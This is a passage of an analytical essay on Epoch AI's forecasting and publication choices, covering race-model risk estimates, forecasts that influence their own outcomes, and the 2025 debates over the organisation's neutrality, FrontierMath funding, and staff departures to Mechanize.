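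Neither base model includes a regulator, and adding one changes the answer. Suppose, in the case with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, that a rule requires both teams to keep a safety level of at least 0.3. When capabilities are public, the rival can no longer drop to zero, so the leader can choose 0.3 plus the size of the gap. In the close race above, its safety level rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The average risk falls from 42% to 22% with public knowledge and from 33% to 29% with private knowledge, so public knowledge is now safer. This calculation extends the 2013 model and does not appear in either paper. It assumes that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the rule on everybody in the race, which the EU cannot yet do. The race argument against publishing is therefore weakest where regulators can enforce safety rules, which is also where the policy argument for publishing is strongest.

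With public knowledge and µ = 2, halving the enmity between teams lowers the risk from 42% to 23%, a bigger improvement than keeping capabilities private. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams could also agree to leave the dangerous equilibrium together, and note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. Teams that have agreed to be careful need a way to check whether the others are keeping the agreement, and compute records could be part of that.

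### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

Much trend research involves forecasting, and people who read a forecast can make it come true or prevent it. Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 forecasting specialists from academia, business, healthcare, government and other fields about the harm that forecasts can do. One described how an opinion poll that shows a party winning easily can lead voters not to bother voting. Some countries have banned such polls for this reason. *Responsible forecasting* also discusses bank runs, in which the reaction to bad news can ruin a whole banking system. The paper doesn't report how often such harms occur, and none of its examples concerns AI trends.

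A forecast of AI trends could change the trend it describes if its readers are able to influence the outcome and wouldn't have acted the same way without it. Large AI companies meet the first condition, because their spending mostly determines how fast training compute grows. If each plans to increase its compute fivefold a year because it expects the others to, the trend will continue for as long as they can pay for it. Epoch AI's chart could create that expectation, but so could a rival's announcement of a new data centre, and companies know their own plans better than any forecaster does. Investors are more likely to meet the second condition than the first, since few of them can have much effect on total compute. The forecast that training text would run out is the clearest example of one that might help prevent what it predicts, because it gives readers a reason to look for substitutes.

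Rostami-Tabar and colleagues say that one way to judge the harm is to compare what happens if the forecaster publishes with what happens if they don't. The comparison has to include the harm from not publishing. After an earthquake killed about 300 people in the Italian town of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted a group of seismologists of manslaughter for failing to warn residents, although most of the convictions were overturned on appeal. If Epoch AI withheld its research, regulators might not learn that hundreds of models exceed a threshold until the notifications arrived, which would leave them less time to prepare.

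The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP may change how many models exceed it. Erben and colleagues expect such rules to push developers towards methods that need less compute or fall outside the legal definition of compute. If many developers stay just below the threshold, the forecast of how many models will exceed it will be too high. Some of these developers will have built weaker models, as the rule's defenders hope, but others may have built equally capable ones that the regulator never hears about. A count of models above the threshold doesn't show how many developers did each.

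## Epoch AI's neutrality and the objections of 2025

Before 2025, people who worried about Epoch AI's work usually asked about one publication at a time, and Sevilla could explain why that publication did little harm. In 2025 they began to ask about the organisation itself. Some asked whether Epoch AI was trying to make AI safer at all, while others had assumed that it was and felt let down.

### Claybrough's question

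Jonathan Claybrough put the question in a short post on LessWrong, probably in January 2025. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, quoted Sevilla's reply that April as three months old, according to *You Better Mechanize*, a newsletter post by Zvi Mowshowitz. Claybrough's argument went roughly as follows:

1. Epoch AI tells investors and policymakers that AI is a huge economic opportunity, points out the bottlenecks, and builds benchmarks that developers can aim at.
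2. This work speeds up AI.
3. Nobody yet knows how to align AGI.
4. Epoch AI is therefore making a catastrophe more likely.

He described the third step as a common assumption on LessWrong, so a reader who is optimistic about alignment can reject the conclusion without disputing anything about Epoch AI. The conclusion also depends on how much publication speeds up AI, which is the second step. If publication brings AI forward by only a few days, a modest benefit to safety could outweigh the harm.

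Claybrough also complained that he couldn't see the benefit. Epoch AI didn't seem to use its platform to warn people about serious risks from AI. In a recent podcast its staff had talked at length about AI replacing human workers within five to ten years, and he thought they never hinted that this might be dangerous. Yet its funders included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who both say they care about those risks. He asked what he was missing and said he really wanted to know.

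Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, saw no problem. As far as he knew, most of Epoch AI's staff worried about AI risk, though they tended to expect advanced AI later than many people on LessWrong did. He thought the podcast was for insiders who had already heard the arguments, and that repeating them in everything would be "annoying and preachy". In his view, Epoch AI contributed by telling people where AI was heading, which it could do without discussing risk.

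Another commenter agreed that not every episode had to mention risk but thought it would be odd never to mention it. Listeners might conclude that they needn't worry if such well-informed people weren't worried. The reply was that many other well-informed people worry in public, and that visible disagreement prompts people to look into a question for themselves.

Nobody in the thread had evidence about who listened to the podcast or what they took from it. Nanda's point is strong for listeners who already follow the safety debate, but weaker for Epoch AI's wider audience, because an official or fund manager who knows AI mainly through a cost chart may not have heard from people who worry about AI safety.

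### Sevilla's answer

Sevilla replied at length. He said that he was speaking personally, that he hadn't coordinated the reply with his colleagues, and that other managers might not endorse it. The reply is therefore good evidence of what Epoch AI's director thought, but not of its official policy.

He wrote that he took AI risks seriously and had co-founded Epoch AI partly to get evidence about them. But he had become more sceptical over the previous two years because of how society had reacted to AI, his own part in several risk evaluations, and AI's more gradual development than he had expected ten years earlier. He now worried less about a violent AI takeover than about the concentration of AI development, or how ordinary humans would keep their wealth in the very long run.

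He also said that he "selfishly" wanted AI to arrive soon enough to benefit his parents, his friends and himself, and that he would accept some added risk for this, but not an unlimited amount. At the time he favoured slightly faster development, though he felt very nervous about this view and called his beliefs "brittle".

The managers had chosen not to discuss AI risk publicly or work on measuring it. Sevilla tried to reconstruct why. They disagreed about the risk, so they had no shared view to present. They thought the evidence fell short of the standard they wanted for their writing, and they believed that talking about risk would put off readers and partners who were sceptical of it.

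The first two reasons suit an organisation that wants to report only what it can support. The last is harder to defend because it depends on how an audience will react. Epoch AI later promised always to share what the data shows without tailoring it to a narrative. Leaving out a subject to keep an audience is a mild form of tailoring, even if the evidence on that subject is thin.

Claybrough had suggested five possible explanations for Epoch AI's behaviour, and Sevilla's reply covers all of them.

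| Claybrough's suggestion | Sevilla's reply |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy is unsure how large the risk is and funds forecasts to help it decide | Mostly yes. He thought the foundation mainly wanted evidence for its own models, and two senior people there had praised the paper on algorithmic progress for that reason |
| Epoch AI thinks the risk is unlikely and wants faster progress | Partly true of him. The staff included very worried people and sceptics, and the more outspoken ones leaned sceptical |
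| Governments will handle AGI better if they know it is important and may come soon | Close to his own view, that reliable evidence improves discussion and decisions |
| Epoch AI says what it believes without selecting | Only in part. It prefers to discuss abstractions it has studied, such as the shrinking share of the economy that humans may own |
| Epoch AI is waiting until it has more influence before it talks about risk | No. Some stakeholders wanted this, but he was not comfortable with it |

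He also wrote that Open Philanthropy had no control over what Epoch AI published, and that he had turned down topics its staff suggested.

Near the end of his reply, he wrote that Epoch AI was "willing to make some tradeoffs", such as publishing FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, and a paper on distributed training (spreading one training run over many machines or sites), both of which "plausibly speed up AI development". In 2022 he had argued that talk of scaling was unlikely to make major companies invest much more. By 2025 he was defending some publications even if they did speed up AI, because he thought the information was worth it. To refute this defense, a critic would have to show that a publication sped up AI too much, not just that it had some effect, and he hadn't said what amount would be too much.

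### "Decidedly neutral"

In June 2025, Epoch AI officially declared itself "decidedly neutral" as an organisation on whether advancing AI would benefit society. Its staff were divided on the question, as was the wider AI community. Epoch AI said it would continue to do projects that advanced AI, or slowed it down, as long as their main purpose was to improve public understanding.

Epoch AI can have no opinion on whether faster AI is good and still make AI faster, and Sevilla acknowledged that many of its projects may help advance the technology. The 2025 test considers only a project's purpose and doesn't mention weighing harms against benefits, which staff did in 2022. Epoch AI didn't say that it had dropped the older rules, and it may still apply them alongside the new test.

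Epoch AI is similarly neutral on policy. It will point out a policy's consequences but won't officially recommend one, though its staff may give personal opinions. In its own example, it might estimate how many developers a compute threshold would affect, and add that keeping the rule narrow would mean raising the threshold. Sevilla had gone further under his own name when he and three others wrote the study for the European Commission that recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. This is consistent with Epoch AI's neutrality, but a reader who sees the director's name on a recommendation may not distinguish his opinion from the organization's.

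### Who knew that OpenAI was paying

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps private. OpenAI commissioned the benchmark and, in June 2025, was the only AI company with access to it. While building the benchmark, Epoch AI told contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they asked. Sevilla called this a mistake and admitted that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in the results for its models.

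For later benchmarks, Epoch AI promised to tell every contributor who was paying and not to release a benchmark without naming its funders. It also promised to keep ownership of the benchmarks and give AI companies equal access, either by publishing each benchmark or by letting any company use it for a fee.

The failure is awkward for Epoch AI's case for openness. Its main argument is that insiders know things about AI that outsiders don't, and that it exists to narrow this gap. Here it widened the gap, because OpenAI and Epoch AI knew who had paid for the work while many of the people doing it did not. But the complaint is that Epoch AI disclosed too little, so it gives little support to critics who want the organisation to publish less, except as a reason to doubt its judgement.

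Benchmarks might also speed up AI progress, but in a different way from a chart of past compute. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a post reprinted by Mowshowitz that tests of AI ability are very important for focusing the attention of AI companies. If he is right, a hard benchmark may speed up progress by giving engineers a target, and a company with exclusive access benefits more than its competitors. The defence that companies already know what Epoch AI publishes doesn't work for FrontierMath, because it was new and OpenAI thought it worth paying for.

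### When forecasters leave

In April 2025 Besiroglu and two other researchers from Epoch AI announced Mechanize, a start-up that makes training data and tests for automating ordinary work. Epoch AI later counted four departures. In *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, Dyos (2025) reported for Fortune that the head of the campaign group PauseAI US had called Besiroglu a traitor. Another X user took the news as near confirmation that Epoch AI's research was feeding directly into frontier AI work. The launch shows only that people who had studied AI trends thought they could make money from automation, which they could have concluded from the published charts.

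Chris Leong made a more careful criticism on LessWrong. He argued that forecasting organisations benefit from hiring people with varied opinions, because this counters bias, and depend on others feeling free to talk to them. Both become harder if staff who worry less about AI risk use what they learn to profit from the AI boom in ways that speed it up. He thought highly of Epoch AI's research but said that funders now had less reason to believe the organisation did more good than harm.

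An Epoch AI employee replied that this attitude was "a recipe for creating an intellectual bubble". The employee wrote that people will use what they learn for the purposes they think best, and that the AI safety community would be worse off if it relied only on forecasts from committed advocates. Leong answered that everyone should listen to the best forecasters whatever they believe, but that funding them was a separate decision. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer the employee. If funders support only forecasters who share their worries, most of the good forecasts may come from such people in a few years.

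Others discussed whether forecasters should have a professional duty, like a doctor's or a lawyer's, that limits how they use information they receive on the job. One commenter asked what information the founders of Mechanize had misused. The commenter also pointed out that few people in AI safety object when someone leaves OpenAI over safety and then uses what they learned there against its wishes. Leong replied that the founders were "recklessly accelerating AI". The commenter said Leong should have said so at the start, since trust and information sharing weren't really the problem. This seems right, at least in this case, because Leong had not named anything that the three founders had learned in confidence.

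Open publication also weakens Leong's worry. A competitor can download Epoch AI's database as easily as a former employee can, so a person who leaves takes away only experience, contacts and private conversations, and these give less of an advantage the more Epoch AI publishes. The worry is more serious for data quality, because Epoch AI had to use secondhand reports to estimate GPT-4's compute, and such estimates will get worse if people become more guarded around its staff.

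Leong returned to the subject of hiring and values in *casebash's shortform*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as casebash. He acknowledged that people might want to support someone diligent, honest, wise and responsible even if that person's views were the opposite of their own, but thought that shared values matter when someone lacks those qualities.

Under a separate post about Mechanize on the same forum, a commenter asked whether a nonprofit whose views change should offer to return its unspent donations. Epoch AI had been raising money in early 2023 to last until September 2025, so it could have been spending donations from people who thought its director was more worried than he had since become. The commenter compared this to a left-wing campaign group that moves towards the centre and keeps its old supporters' money. But Epoch AI had asked for money to study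 AI trends and had done so. The commenter accepted that donors had arguably got the research they paid for, and did not claim that Epoch AI owed anybody a refund.

People also disagreed about whether Epoch AI had ever been a safety organisation. Its launch announcement had promised to clarify when and how transformative AI would arrive, not to make it safe. But Open Philanthropy had recorded its grant under risks from advanced AI, and Epoch AI raised money and recruited on a forum full of people who worried about those risks, so donors could easily have assumed more agreement than there was. Habryka thought that the people at Epoch AI had clearly presented themselves as caring about safety, and quoted Sevilla's line about taking the risks seriously. Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch AI, had also said in that reply that he would like AI to go slightly faster. Tao Lin, who had talked with the three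 founders over several years, gave Mowshowitz's readers a different account in a post on X. He said they had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to acceleration, and that he didn't feel betrayed.

### Dickens and the price of candour

Michael Dickens, who writes on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, used Epoch AI as one of several examples in a post about why he found it hard to trust that people in AI safety care about safety. Like others, he had believed that Epoch AI existed to reduce the risk of human extinction, and he had learned only that week that it didn't. He cited OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, the departures, and Sevilla's support for faster AI.

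He thought this last position very hard to justify, even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a million, unless one gives almost no weight to people who haven't been born. If 10¹⁶ people might live in the future, a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all means an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. Dickens accepted one correction, that advanced AI might also reduce other threats to humanity, so delay has risks too. Nanda raised another objection. He cared about the future but rejected moral views that treat the concerns of people alive today as negligible by comparison.

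Sevilla had discussed this choice explicitly on X, where he put the chance that AI turns out badly for humans overall at 15%. He wouldn't accept a hundred-year delay that reduced it to 1%, since almost everyone he knew would be dead by then, but he would seriously consider a delay that reduced it a hundredfold. He added that he didn't think people actually faced this choice. For Sevilla, a few weeks' delay harms people he can name, while for Dickens it is a small sacrifice to protect a very large number of people who don't exist yet.

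Dickens also wrote that he felt bad about singling out Epoch AI and Sevilla, because they were being "unusually forthcoming about their motivations", which exposed them to criticism. He called this noble. His rough guess was that for every organisation as open as Epoch AI, at least three others only pretended to care about extinction. He gave no evidence for the ratio, and it would be hard to find any. But he had noticed a real problem with incentives, since Sevilla would have given his critics much less to quote if he had sent Claybrough two bland sentences.

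Replies to Dickens turned into an argument about Sevilla's motives. Nanda thought Sevilla sincerely wanted to reduce catastrophic risk, among other aims. Another commenter thought this goal had little influence on Epoch AI's choices and that Sevilla mostly valued the work for other reasons. A third suggested that both were looking for a more specific purpose than Epoch AI has. In this view, Epoch AI may simply believe that people who understand something important tend to handle it better, much as a donor might give cash to poor families without predicting what each will buy. This fits Sevilla's essay best, where he claims only that better information leads to better decisions on average.

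### Which parts depend on trust

Sevilla's motives can't settle whether Epoch AI should publish a particular trend. He argues for openness on the grounds that outsiders know too little about AI and will make better decisions if they know more, and that reasoning doesn't depend on why anyone publishes. The objection that publishing accelerates AI doesn't depend on motives either, because a fund manager learns the same thing from a cost chart whether the person who drew it wants AI to speed up or to stop.

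Sevilla made a similar point on the Effective Altruism Forum. He disagreed with both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, a scenario by forecasters who thought superhuman AI might be only a few years away, yet both relied heavily on Epoch AI's work. Anyone can check that work, whatever they think of him. So readers who trusted the 2022 doubling time had no reason to stop trusting it when they learned that its first author wanted slightly faster AI.

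Readers can recalculate Epoch AI's published estimates, but they can't check analysis it chose not to do, so its motives matter more when it chooses what to study. Its managers had decided against working on risk measurement. Over time, this could give the public a detailed picture of AI's growth and a vague one of its dangers, even if every number it published were correct. Some other organisations fill that gap, but few have Epoch AI's reach.

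Deciding what to withhold depends even more on trust, because the 2022 rules left it mostly to the staff. If the staff have become less worried about AI since then, outsiders would see only that more papers came out. In 2022 Sevilla gave rough totals of projects dropped and passages cut. Similar totals now would show whether the change in his views has changed what Epoch AI withholds.
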